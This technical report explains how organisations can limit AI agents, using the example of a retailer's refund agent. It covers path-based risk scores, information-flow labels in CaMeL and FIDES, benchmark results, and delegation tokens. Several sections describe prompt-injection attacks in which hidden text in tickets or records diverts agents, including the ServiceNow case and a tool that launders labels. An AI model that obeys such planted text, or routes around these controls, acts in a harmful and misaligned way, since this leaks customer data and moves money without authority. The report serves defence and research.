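The Agent Governance Toolkit does not detect harmful combinations of permitted calls. In an example from Microsoft, a policy lets an agent read a database and post on Slack, so the agent could post the company's customer list in a public channel. Microsoft suggests blocking outgoing text that matches certain patterns and capping the number of tool calls. Pattern matching can catch a card number, but probably not a summary of a confidential personnel document, which is another of Microsoft's examples. A cap does little to prevent a leak that needs only two calls, one to read the data and one to post it.

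Microsoft was also working on checks that cover a whole workflow. In one, which Siddique demonstrated in May 2026, the agent declares its planned actions before it starts. A person or program approves the plan, and the toolkit then compares each action with it. This would detect an agent that planned only to read records and then tried to send an email. Under the "soft-block" setting, the email would still go out, and the agent would only lose some of its trust score. The check would not detect the leak to the courier, because a sensible plan for a damaged parcel includes both the lookup and the email. Siddique also describes limits on the combined activity of several agents, but these add up quantities such as calls per minute and do not track where data goes.

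The later Agent Control Specification comes closer, because it can compare labels on data with a tool's clearance, such as "internal". But it keeps no history, so the host has to track the sensitivity of what the agent has read. Microsoft says the toolkit's next version will adopt the specification as its policy language. Rubinlake's assessment, which mentions version 4.0.0, still lists malicious sequences of permitted actions among the things the toolkit does not detect. An organisation that uses the toolkit should therefore expect to record what its agents read and to write its own rules about combinations of tool calls.

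### Scoring an action by the path that led to it

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for such rules, which they call policies on paths. Each policy *j* is a function

*π*ⱼ(*A*, *P*, *s*, *Σ*) → a number from 0 to 1,

where *A* is the agent, *P* its execution path so far, *s* the action it proposes, and *Σ* a shared state that holds facts from outside this path, such as what other agents have accessed. The number is meant to be the probability that the action would violate the policy. The policy engine combines the numbers into one score:

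*v* = 1 − ∏(1 − *π*ⱼ).

Suppose the retailer grades data from 0 to 5 for sensitivity, and the refund agent has read an order record at level 3. It now proposes an email to the courier. The paper's policy against leaks divides the highest level the agent has read by the top of the scale whenever an action sends data outside, so it returns 3/5 = 0.6. Another policy returns a higher score as the path gets longer. If the retailer allows 50 steps and the agent has taken ten, this policy returns 0.2. The combined score is

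*v* = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

The organisation chooses the scores at which the engine passes an action, pauses it or blocks it. If the retailer paused anything above 0.5, a clerk would have to review this email. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to return only 0 or 1. A single 1 makes the combined score 1, so the formula then follows the familiar rule that any prohibition blocks the action.

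The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. If the two violations in the example always occurred together, the probability would be 0.6, and if they never did, it would be 0.8. Policies that examine the same email will often overlap. If two departments each added the same leak policy, those two policies alone would give the email a score of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, although the risk would still be 0.6. Kaptein and colleagues claim that the score does not grow artificially with the number of policies, but later list this growth among their open problems. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a score of 0.64, which could stop an action that no single policy would have stopped.

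The inputs are not probabilities either. Level 3 of 5 is a position on a scale that somebody chose, and having taken ten of 50 steps does not mean there is a 20 percent chance of a violation. The paper reports no experiments. Kyvvu, the company behind its reference implementation, treats the scores as indicators of severity, because calibrating them would require many paths that people had already judged. The retailer could use a score of 0.68 to decide which emails a clerk should see, but it should not tell an auditor that 68 percent of such emails are leaks.

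The paper's accounting can also miss a leak that happens before a task's final step. Kaptein and colleagues take each task's score at its final step and add up these scores to check the organisation's risk budget. They also recommend testing new policies in a mode that logs scores without acting on them. Suppose the retailer does this, and the agent sends the order history at a score of 0.68 and then closes the ticket. Closing a ticket sends nothing outside, so the leak policy returns 0. The path now has 11 steps, so the other policy returns 0.22, and the task enters the budget at 0.22 instead of 0.68.

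Kaptein and colleagues say that every score reflects the whole path because each policy receives it, but their leak policy receives the path without counting past violations. In enforcement mode, the engine could still have stopped the email because it calculates the score before the email goes out. The fault is in the budget, and the retailer could correct it by recording each task's highest score instead of its last.

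Another of the paper's policies requires human approval before an external action, but checks only that an approval appears somewhere in the path. Once a clerk had approved one harmless email, the policy would allow every later email. The retailer's rule avoids this by tying each approval to one exact refund.

More fundamentally, the leak policy ignores what the email contains. After the agent opens a level 5 record, even an email that says only "Thank you, we have received the parcel" scores 1. To distinguish that email from a leak, the system has to track which data went into it.

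### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and carries them along as programs copy and combine it. Computer scientists developed the theory in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents, using two kinds of label. An *integrity* label records whether the data is trusted, and a *confidentiality* label lists who may read it.

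When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted, and only people who may read all of the parts may read the whole. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, then

*R*(*x* combined with *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Suppose the customer, the retailer's staff and the courier may all read the delivery address, but only the customer and the staff may read the order history. Only the customer and the staff may then read an email that contains both, so the system will not send it to the courier. It can send the courier an email that contains only the address. If the agent combined two customers' order histories, only the staff could read the result.

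The system checks the labels against two basic rules before each tool call. The *permitted flow* rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The *trusted action* rule allows an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Either rule would stop the leak in the example, because the courier isn't permitted to read the order history and the request for it came from an untrusted email.

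A language model mixes everything in its input, so the safe assumption is that each output depends on all of it. Once the refund agent has read one ticket, everything it proposes counts as untrusted, and the trusted action rule would block every refund.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the first, CaMeL. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. When a step involves untrusted text, such as finding a date in an email, a quarantined model with no tools extracts the answer. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, labels it with its sources and permitted readers, and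 checks these labels against the policy before each tool call. Hidden text can still corrupt the answer, but it cannot give the privileged model new instructions.

In CaMeL the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, relaxes this. Its planner may open a variable and read the text inside, but afterwards its actions count as untrusted. Many tasks do not require this. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, sent to a colleague on Slack:

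1. The planner calls the email tool. The software stores the untrusted text in variables and gives the planner their names.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise the contents. The summary goes into another variable.
3. The planner calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name, which came from the user, and the name of the summary variable. The software inserts the text.

A hidden instruction in one of the emails cannot change the recipient, though it could still make the summary wrong or empty.

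The refund agent's task is harder because its next action depends on the ticket. For such cases, FIDES can limit the quarantined model to an answer such as yes or no. The planner could ask whether the customer reports a damaged item, and a policy could accept such a small answer as safe. An attacker could still control the answer, but a dishonest customer can already do that by lying. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature in their experiments, so its practical value is uncertain.

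In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES with its policy checks switched off carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening variables and following what it read. With the checks on, no agent carried out any. Hiding text therefore provided most of the protection in FIDES, but only the policy checks reduced the number to zero.

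That zero depends on how Costa and colleagues counted attacks and labelled data. They did not count attacks that only altered text, such as a summary, or that led to actions the policy permits. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real organisation does not know in advance where attackers will hide their instructions, so its labels will fit the attacks less well.

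The checks also prevented a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the text is untrusted. Other failures came from the model confusing variables, and a stronger model did better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

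One task succeeded but is worrying for a different reason. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The subject lines were hidden because they were untrusted, so the agent used the amounts and dates, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password. It violated no policy, but it made the decision with less information.

### Planning around the labels

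FIDES does not give the planner the policy, and often the first sign of a restriction is that the software blocks an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES and describes the labels and rules to the planner. Before the planner opens a variable, it is supposed to justify doing so and list the actions it plans to take afterwards.

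Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual way of measuring lost task completion. Earlier studies compared a restricted agent that receives no human approvals with an unrestricted agent that in effect gets one for every action. In practice, many organisations would require approval for the unrestricted agent's important actions. The fairer question is how many tasks each agent can finish without asking anyone. These are the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

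| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every important action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, which asks only when a check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels give an agent more freedom, but only if an organisation accepts that actions that pass the checks need no human review. Kolluri and colleagues limit this claim to security, because labels do not detect a model's misunderstandings.

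With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES, 19.2 compared with 36.8 across the tasks each completed. Part of the reduction comes from letting the user *endorse* a text. If an email contains ten errands, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions, but the endorsement also covers any hidden eleventh errand. The experiments assumed that people would reject the attacker's requests, whereas Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. An organisation that allows endorsement should at least limit it to particular senders and types of action.

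PRUDENTIA also stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, and needed no approvals there. The attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so PRUDENTIA never had to open the untrusted text.

### What the benchmarks reward

A defence that holds an agent to its first plan works well on tasks that the first plan is enough to complete. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to replan as it works. An agent asked to pay the bill in a named file, for example, doesn't need to replan, because it can predict from the start that it will read the file and send money. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require replanning, and they take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

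Li and colleagues report severe losses for CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), they found that CaMeL completed no tasks and allowed no successful attacks with any model they tested, the same result as an agent that does nothing. Some of the loss may come from the policies rather than the design, since *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests on the grounds that CaMeL requires extensive policies for each set of tasks.

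Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can also make it look stronger than it is, because real attackers adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which defences inside the model went from stopping nearly every attack to letting through more than 90 percent once attackers adapted. In its own preliminary test of one defence outside the model, 2.6 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded. The paper leaves CaMeL for future work.

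These benchmarks mostly measure whether hidden text can divert an agent, which is only one way for permitted calls to produce a forbidden result. *ChainWatch* reports that no existing benchmark has labelled records of sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack. It therefore evaluates its design by working through scenarios on paper, which does not show how often the design would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

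### Where the tracking breaks down

The guarantees hold only if the labels are right. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) demonstrates a failure in CaMeL using a tool that its deployer has wrongly declared free of side effects. The tool receives the text of a private email in one call and returns it in the next. CaMeL labels the returned text public, so its policy lets the agent send it to an untrusted recipient. CaMeL blocks the agent from sending the private email directly, and its default policy would also have blocked the tool's first call without the false declaration. The retailer should therefore make such declarations only for tools whose code it has reviewed, and repeat the review after every update.

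A policy can also let confidential data out even when the labels are correct. Kolluri and colleagues allow an outgoing message if it satisfies either the permitted flow rule or the trusted action rule. Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to send the courier the delivery details, and the model adds the order history by mistake. The request came from a trusted person and no untrusted text was involved, so the message passes under the trusted action rule. Requiring both rules would stop it, but a disclosure the clerk did intend would also be blocked until someone approved it.

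Paraphrase is harder to track than a variable that software copies unchanged. A model can read an order history and write, "She has had trouble with several deliveries this year." The sentence shares no phrase with the record but discloses part of it. FIDES gives the sentence the labels of everything in the model's input, which is safe but also restricts sentences that disclose nothing. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two attempts at more precise tracking. NeuroTaint follows influence through both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. Other methods ask a language model to judge where information went, but that model can be wrong. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that methods based on tracked variables or repeated model runs add substantial delay.

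An agent can also reveal information by its choice of actions. Suppose it opens a fraud case only for customers with an earlier dispute on record. Anyone who can see that it opened a case can infer the dispute, even if the case file contains nothing confidential. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee because preventing them would block too many useful actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such leaks can be efficient, so an attacker may be able to extract more than an occasional yes-or-no answer.

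Generated code can combine several operations into one step. If a coding agent writes a script that reads a customer file and uploads it, the path may show only that the agent ran a script. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a sandbox that reports each of the script's operations to the policy engine as a separate step. CaMeL also has a model write code, but runs it in its own interpreter, which labels every value. An ordinary Python program produces no such record. Without one, an organisation should assume that the script's output contains everything the script could have read, and block the script's network access.

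Data can lose its label when an agent saves it to memory that outlasts a session. The agent might save a note about a customer's order history, and a later session might read the note as ordinary text. Kaptein and colleagues' scheme starts a new path for each task, and the shared state records data sensitivity only for active tasks. FIDES can in principle carry a label into storage and back, but only if the memory tool saves the label with the note. The retailer could avoid the problem by giving the refund agent no long-term memory, since the agent can look up past refunds in the payment records.

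If the retailer marks every ticket and courier email as untrusted, the agent will often have to ask a clerk for permission, which can lead to approval fatigue. Marking them as trusted would avoid these requests but remove the labels' protection against hidden instructions.

For the refund agent, a narrower tool would be safer and cheaper than tracking labels. The retailer could replace free-text emails to couriers with a claim form that accepts an order number and a type of damage from a fixed list. The form's software would look up the parcel number and the courier's address itself. The agent could still read the order history, but the form would have no field for it.

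## When agents call other agents

The refund agent may pass a refund to the payments agent, which issues it through the retailer's refund server. Suppose other departments also use the payments agent, so the server lets it refund up to $5,000 on any order and pay suppliers. If the refund agent could use any of these permissions just by sending the payments agent a request, its own $100 limit would have no effect.

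### Authority along a chain

A chain of agents should have only the authority that the user, every agent and the task all allow. Let *U* be the set of actions the user may authorise, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ the sets that each agent may carry out or request, and *T* the set that the task permits. The chain's authority is then

*A*(chain) = *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ ∩ *T*.

The words "or request" are needed because the refund agent has no payment key and so cannot move money itself. If its set contained only what it can do directly, the intersection would contain no refunds, and delegating would be pointless.

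Suppose the customer's order contains the $38 kettle and a $350 coffee machine, and her ticket is only about the kettle.

| Action by the payments agent | In the refund agent's set | In the payments agent's set | In the task's set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $38 for the kettle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Refund $45 on the same order | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| Refund $350 for the coffee machine | No | Yes | No | Deny |
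| Refund $38 on another customer's order | No | Yes | No | Deny |
| Pay a supplier's $600 invoice | No | Yes | No | Deny |
| Email the customer | Yes | No | Yes | Deny; the refund agent can send the email itself |

The table leaves out *U* because the authority here comes from the retailer, not the customer, and the retailer could authorise every action listed. *U* matters when an employee starts the chain. If a trainee clerk with a $30 limit asked for the $38 kettle refund, the rule would deny it, even though both agents may refund that amount. A manager could still approve that one refund, in which case the manager's limit would replace the trainee's.

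### The payments agent as a confused deputy

Now suppose hidden text in the ticket leads the refund agent to request $350 for the coffee machine. The payments agent confirms that the request comes from the refund agent and that $350 is within its own $5,000 limit, then pays without checking what the refund agent may request.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) attributes the confused deputy problem to the caller naming the resource while the deputy supplies its own standing authority. The remedy is to send the authority with the request, so that the payments agent uses the refund agent's permission for this ticket instead of its own general permission.

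In November 2025, AppOmni, a security company, reported a related weakness in the AI agents of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage support tickets. A user with few permissions could leave instructions in a record. When an agent working for a more privileged employee read the record, it could call a more capable agent to change other records with that employee's permissions.

Both the employee and the second agent were entitled to make those changes. Only *T*, the task the employee had set, would have ruled them out, and no check compared the changes with *T*. ServiceNow regarded the behaviour as intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni advised customers to require human approval for powerful agents and to put agents with different duties in separate teams, so that a simple agent cannot find a powerful one. These settings reduce the risk, but they do not compare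 an agent's actions with *T*.

### What token exchange records

The usual way to pass authority along a chain is *token exchange*, an extension of OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published in January 2020 as RFC 8693. It lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next service. Suppose a clerk asks the refund agent for a refund, and the refund agent calls the payments agent:

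1. The refund agent's host sends the request with a token that names the clerk as the subject and the refund agent as the *actor*, the party acting for her.
2. The payments agent's host sends that token to the authorisation server, together with a second token that proves the payments agent's identity. It names the refund server as the destination and lists the scopes it wants.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and applies its policy.
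4. If the policy permits the exchange, the authorisation server issues a new token for the refund server.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes this from impersonation, where the new token identifies only the clerk and the refund server cannot tell that an agent is involved. If a host sends no second token, the result is impersonation.

With delegation, the main contents of the new token might be:

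```
{
  "aud": "refund-server",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` entry names the current actor, and the entry nested inside it names the previous one. A longer chain has more levels, and the innermost entry names the earliest actor.

Jones and colleagues forbid the refund server from using this history to apply the refund agent's $100 limit. In access decisions, the server may consider only the token's top-level entries and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". If the server's rules allow the payments agent $5,000, a $350 refund passes, even though it exceeds the limit of the refund agent listed in the token.

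The authorisation server therefore has to apply the lower limit when it issues the token, and record that limit at the token's top level, where the refund server is allowed to use it. The standard leaves this to each server's policy and does not require a new token to be narrower than the old one. A complete list of actors shows who took part in the chain, but not whether they stayed within their limits.

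The list may also be wrong. The authorisation server must validate each of the two tokens, but the standard does not require it to check that they belong to the same task. A compromised agent with tokens from two tasks could combine them and obtain a properly signed record of a delegation that never took place. An optional entry, `may_act`, restricts who may act for the subject but does not tie the actor to a task. Auditors should compare the list with the agents' own logs before relying on it.

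The exchange creates no lasting link between the tokens either. If the retailer revokes the refund agent's token, the payments agent's token may remain valid until it expires, so it should expire within minutes.

### Delegation that the user signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that users sign a record of what they delegate. Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a *delegation token*, which references the other two (for example, by cryptographic fingerprint) and sets an expiry time and any limits on the agent's authority. A service that trusts the login provider can verify that this user authorised this agent.

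South and colleagues distinguish *task scoping*, which limits what the agent may do, from *resource scoping*, which limits what it may use or change. They would enforce resource limits first because software can list folders and databases more easily than it can define a task such as "draft a financial report". A model would translate the user's plain-language instructions into structured rules, which the user would then review. South and colleagues leave the reliability of this translation to future work.

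The design handles the first step of the chain well, since the user's signature is better evidence than an agent's claim to be acting for her. It suits the refund agent less well, because the customer cannot authorise refunds and a member of the retailer's staff would have to sign. Resource scoping could restrict the agent to the right order, but it would not distinguish a $38 refund from a $388 refund on that order, so the retailer would still need a rule about amounts.

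For longer chains, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that every delegation narrow the agent's scope and that services validate the whole chain. It is a research proposal that no standards body has adopted. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, concludes that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of several agents verify that authority traces back to the original human.

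### Credentials that can only be narrowed

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server at each handover. Two older credential designs, macaroons and Biscuit, avoid this because the holder can narrow a credential's permissions without the server's help but cannot widen them. Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, points out that every service that checks a macaroon must hold the secret key that created it. A dishonest service could therefore create its own macaroons. Biscuit doesn't have that weakness, but it needs its own data format and logic engine.

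Niyikiza adapts the idea to agents and the token formats that OAuth software already uses. For the kettle refund, it would work as follows:

1. The authorisation server gives the refund agent a token that permits refunds of up to $100 on the customer's order. The token is tied to the refund agent's cryptographic key.
2. The refund agent's host derives a second token for the payments agent, which permits only a $38 refund on that order. It signs this token and includes a fingerprint of the first.
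3. The payments agent's host sends both tokens to the refund server and signs the specific call.
4. The refund server verifies the signatures, confirms that the second token is no broader than the first, and compares the call with the second token.

A request for $350 fails because the last token permits only $38. If the payments agent derives another token for $350, the refund server rejects the chain because the new token exceeds the $38 limit of the token it came from. The payments agent also receives the refund agent's broader token as part of the chain, but cannot use it without the refund agent's private key.

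This prevents the confused deputy problem only if the refund server requires such a chain. If the payments agent can use its general $5,000 credential instead, it can still pay the $350. The derived token can also be too broad. If the refund agent's model chooses the amount, hidden text could lead it to write $100 instead of $38, so the host should take the amount from the order record.

Niyikiza acknowledges several limits. The tokens restrict each call, but not how many calls an agent makes or in what order. For irreversible actions such as payments, the server must keep a record of accepted calls to prevent someone from sending the same one again. The draft provides no way to revoke tokens and relies on short lifetimes instead. Formal verification of the narrowing rules is still in progress. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which has built an implementation.

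### Which documents are standards

Anyone can submit an *individual draft* to the IETF. It expires after six months unless the author renews it, and its publication does not mean the IETF supports it. A working group may adopt a draft and send it for approval, which can lead to a published standard. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the OAuth working group alone. DeCock works for Duende, which sells identity software.

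Several of these drafts address gaps in token exchange. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the nested entries identify each actor but not the limits applied at each step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and disclose the list of actors. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to represent actors consistently across different kinds of token.

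Others propose credentials that can only be narrowed. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) limits each step in scope, magnitude and time. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) has the receiver reject the whole chain if any link widens the credential.

The draft closest to publication is Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, which covers calls between organisations.

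| Document | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Proposed Standard, published in 2020 |
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved working-group draft, awaiting publication |
| McGuinness | Individual draft, expires 1 November 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | Individual draft, expires 8 December 2026 |
| Niyikiza | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 |
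| Hassan | Individual draft, expires 4 March 2027 |
| Asor | Individual draft, expires 7 March 2027 |

An organisation can build on token exchange now. It can also experiment with the individual drafts inside its own systems, where it controls both ends of every call, but it should not expect a partner's software to implement them. A supplier that advertises support for an "IETF delegation standard" should be able to name the document it means.

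### How totals escape control

Narrowing each agent's authority does not limit what several agents can do together. Suppose the retailer recalls a faulty kettle, and the refund agent creates ten sub-agents to handle the tickets. Each receives a copy of the refund agent's $2,000 daily limit. No sub-agent has more authority than its parent, so every check on the chain passes, but together the ten can refund $20,000. If each of them created ten more on the same terms, those 100 could refund another $200,000. Limiting the length of the chain would not prevent the first $20,000 in refunds, because it does not restrict how many sub-agents one parent creates.

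The retailer could divide the money and give each sub-agent $200. The sub-agents would then not need to communicate with each other, but a busy one could run out while the others still had money left.

A shared counter avoids this, provided it handles simultaneous requests correctly. Suppose the day's refunds stand at $1,960 and all ten sub-agents check at the same moment whether another $38 would fit. Each check passes, because $1,998 is below the limit. If all ten pay, the total reaches $2,340. The refund server must therefore check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step. The first request then raises the total to $1,998, and the server denies the other nine. The server should release a reservation if the payment fails, but keep it while the outcome is unknown.

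The counter must be tied to the retailer's refund budget rather than to an agent's identity, or every new sub-agent would start from zero. Approval conditions must also apply across agents. If three sub-agents each kept their own history, they could split a $140 claim into payments of less than $50 each, and none would find a record of an earlier refund. The rule that sends a second refund within 30 days to a clerk works only if the server uses one payment record for all sub-agents and counts reserved payments as well as completed ones.

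### Information barriers

An organisation may also need to stop information from passing between its agents. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial institution that must keep its advisory and trading staff apart. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. The reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent would then hold alongside the restricted data, even though neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone.

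The request can breach the barrier too. If the advisory agent asks how many shares the institution holds in a company, the trading agent receives a hint that something may be about to happen to that company. The intersection rule does not prevent this, because both agents may be entitled to send and answer such questions.

Kaptein and colleagues conclude that detection requires seeing both agents' execution paths. A policy engine that covers both could block messages to the trading agent once the advisory agent has opened a deal file. It would also need to track messages relayed through other agents, since the advisory agent could ask a research agent, which might then ask the trading agent. If an institution doesn't need the two agents to communicate, it should not connect them.

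### Calls between organisations

When two agents belong to different organisations, it is rarely possible for anyone to see both. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier company's agent to open a claim for a broken parcel. In the procedure Schwenkschuster and colleagues describe, the refund agent's host first exchanges its token at the retailer's authorisation server for a signed *grant*, a statement addressed to the courier's authorisation server. The host then presents the grant to that server and receives an access token for the courier's system.

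The courier must already trust the retailer's signing key, which usually means the two companies have exchanged keys. The grant should name only the courier's authorisation server, so that the courier cannot present it to a third company. The courier's server must refuse a grant if it cannot identify the subject.

These checks show that the retailer made the statement, but not that it is true. The retailer's authorisation server may add, remove or change information when it creates the grant. The courier cannot inspect the retailer's logs or tell whether hidden text influenced the refund agent. DeCock describes a related proposal that deliberately strips internal details from the grant, which protects the sender's privacy but leaves the receiver with less evidence.

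An agent that accepts delegated tokens needs to check which organisation they came from. In July 2025 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in its identity service, Entra ID, that involved the same check, though not AI agents. A Microsoft service did not properly check which organisation unsigned tokens came from, which let an attacker use them to impersonate users in other organisations.

Human approval is difficult to prove across organisations, because the receiver usually has only the agent's claim that someone approved the request. The draft *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* would let the receiver demand proof. In DeCock's example, an agent attempts a $5,000 wire transfer. The bank's service refuses the request and returns a signed description of the transfer. An authorisation server obtains approval from the right person and issues a token for that transfer alone, and the agent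 tries again. The agent cannot change the description without invalidating the signature. This draft is also an early individual one, so a bank could not rely on other companies' agents to support it.

Until such methods are common, the courier should set limits for the retailer as a whole, such as a daily cap on the number and value of claims it accepts, however many agents send them. Both companies should log the same reference number for each claim and agree in advance when they will share records. The refund agent's host should treat any reply from the courier's agent as untrusted text.

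### What the protocols and products verify

*Agent2Agent* (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is an open protocol that agents use to send tasks to one another. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and the kinds of credential it accepts. A caller obtains one of these credentials outside the protocol and attaches it to each request. The receiver authenticates the caller and then applies its own authorisation rules. Because the protocol leaves those rules to the receiver, a payments agent could follow it correctly and still be a confused deputy.

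The table compares A2A with MCP and three governance products.

| System | What it verifies | What remains for the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | The caller's credential | Whether the caller may request this action, and for whom |
| MCP, with authorisation turned on | That the token is valid, is meant for this tool server and has the right scope | Limits on amounts and records, and the permissions of earlier agents |
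| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | Agents' identities, delegated scopes and the calls it intercepts | Calls that bypass it, and combinations of permitted calls |
| Amazon's AgentCore gateway | Each call that passes through it, against Cedar rules | The truth of the call's arguments, and calls by other routes |
| AgenticRei | Tool calls and messages between agents, against the same rules | Whether credentials are genuine |

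AgenticRei closes a gap by using one set of rules for tool calls and messages. An agent that may not export a dataset should not be able to ask another agent to export it. Joshi and colleagues reduce each action to its subject, operation and resource before the engine evaluates it. This is straightforward when a message has defined fields, but a request such as "please sort this customer out" would need interpretation first, and a model could misinterpret it. The connection to A2A is unfinished, so the prototype has not yet shown how well this works in practice.

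Many tool servers check even less than the table suggests, because authorisation in MCP is optional. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, 99.4 percent of which had no cryptographic identity verification, message signing or replay protection. Sharif conducted the survey himself and promotes a security extension for MCP. The figure covers only these protections, so servers without them may still restrict who can call them.

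None of these systems can work out the retailer's intersection without the retailer's own limits. The refund server should apply those limits. For each request from the payments agent, it should verify the token for the ticket, apply the lowest limit in the chain and reserve the amount from the shared total. It should deny any refund request without a ticket token, even one for $5.

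## Detecting misuse and withdrawing authority

A customer who falsely reports a cracked kettle can satisfy every rule on the refund server, and so can a thief who holds a valid token and asks for small refunds. The retailer needs a way to notice such payments and withdraw the agent's authority before many more go out.

### What the log must hold

To reconstruct a policy engine's decision later, an investigator needs the proposed call, the facts supplied with it, the rules in force at that moment and a record of what followed. The log entry for an $80 refund might contain:

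| Item | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, copy 2, with its model version and a token reference | Find everything else that copy did |
| User | The sender of ticket 5512 | Check that the order was hers |
| Action | Issue a refund | Separate payments from lookups |
| Arguments | Order 88104, $80 | Compare the payment with what the clerk approved |
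| Facts | $640 refunded so far that day; no refund to her in 30 days | Run the rules again |
| Rule version and decision | Version 14; ask a clerk | Tell a bad rule from one that staff changed later |
| Approval | Clerk 17 at 14:06, with the text on her screen | See what she agreed to |
| Result | Paid at 14:07, with the payment provider's reference | Confirm that the money moved |

The refund server should write the log entry before it sends the payment and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the log will contain an entry with no result, and staff can ask the provider about that payment before anyone retries it. The log should include denied calls, because a run of denied refunds may be the earliest sign of hidden instructions in a ticket. It should hold a reference to the token but never the token itself, because anyone who could read the log might use it.

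The agent must have no permission to edit or delete log entries. The linked fingerprints in the Microsoft toolkit's log reveal changed entries, but they do not by themselves reveal entries deleted from the end. If someone deletes the last ten, the shorter chain still passes the check. The retailer can detect such deletions by copying the latest fingerprint to a separate system every minute.

### Alerts that depend on a baseline

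Some events are wrong the first time they happen, such as a payment with no log entry or a call from an agent that staff have stopped, so alerts for them don't require a record of the agent's normal behaviour. Other alerts compare the agent's behaviour with such a record, called a *baseline*. The baseline might include the number of refunds a day, their average amount, the share of tickets that end in a payment, or the usual order of tool calls.

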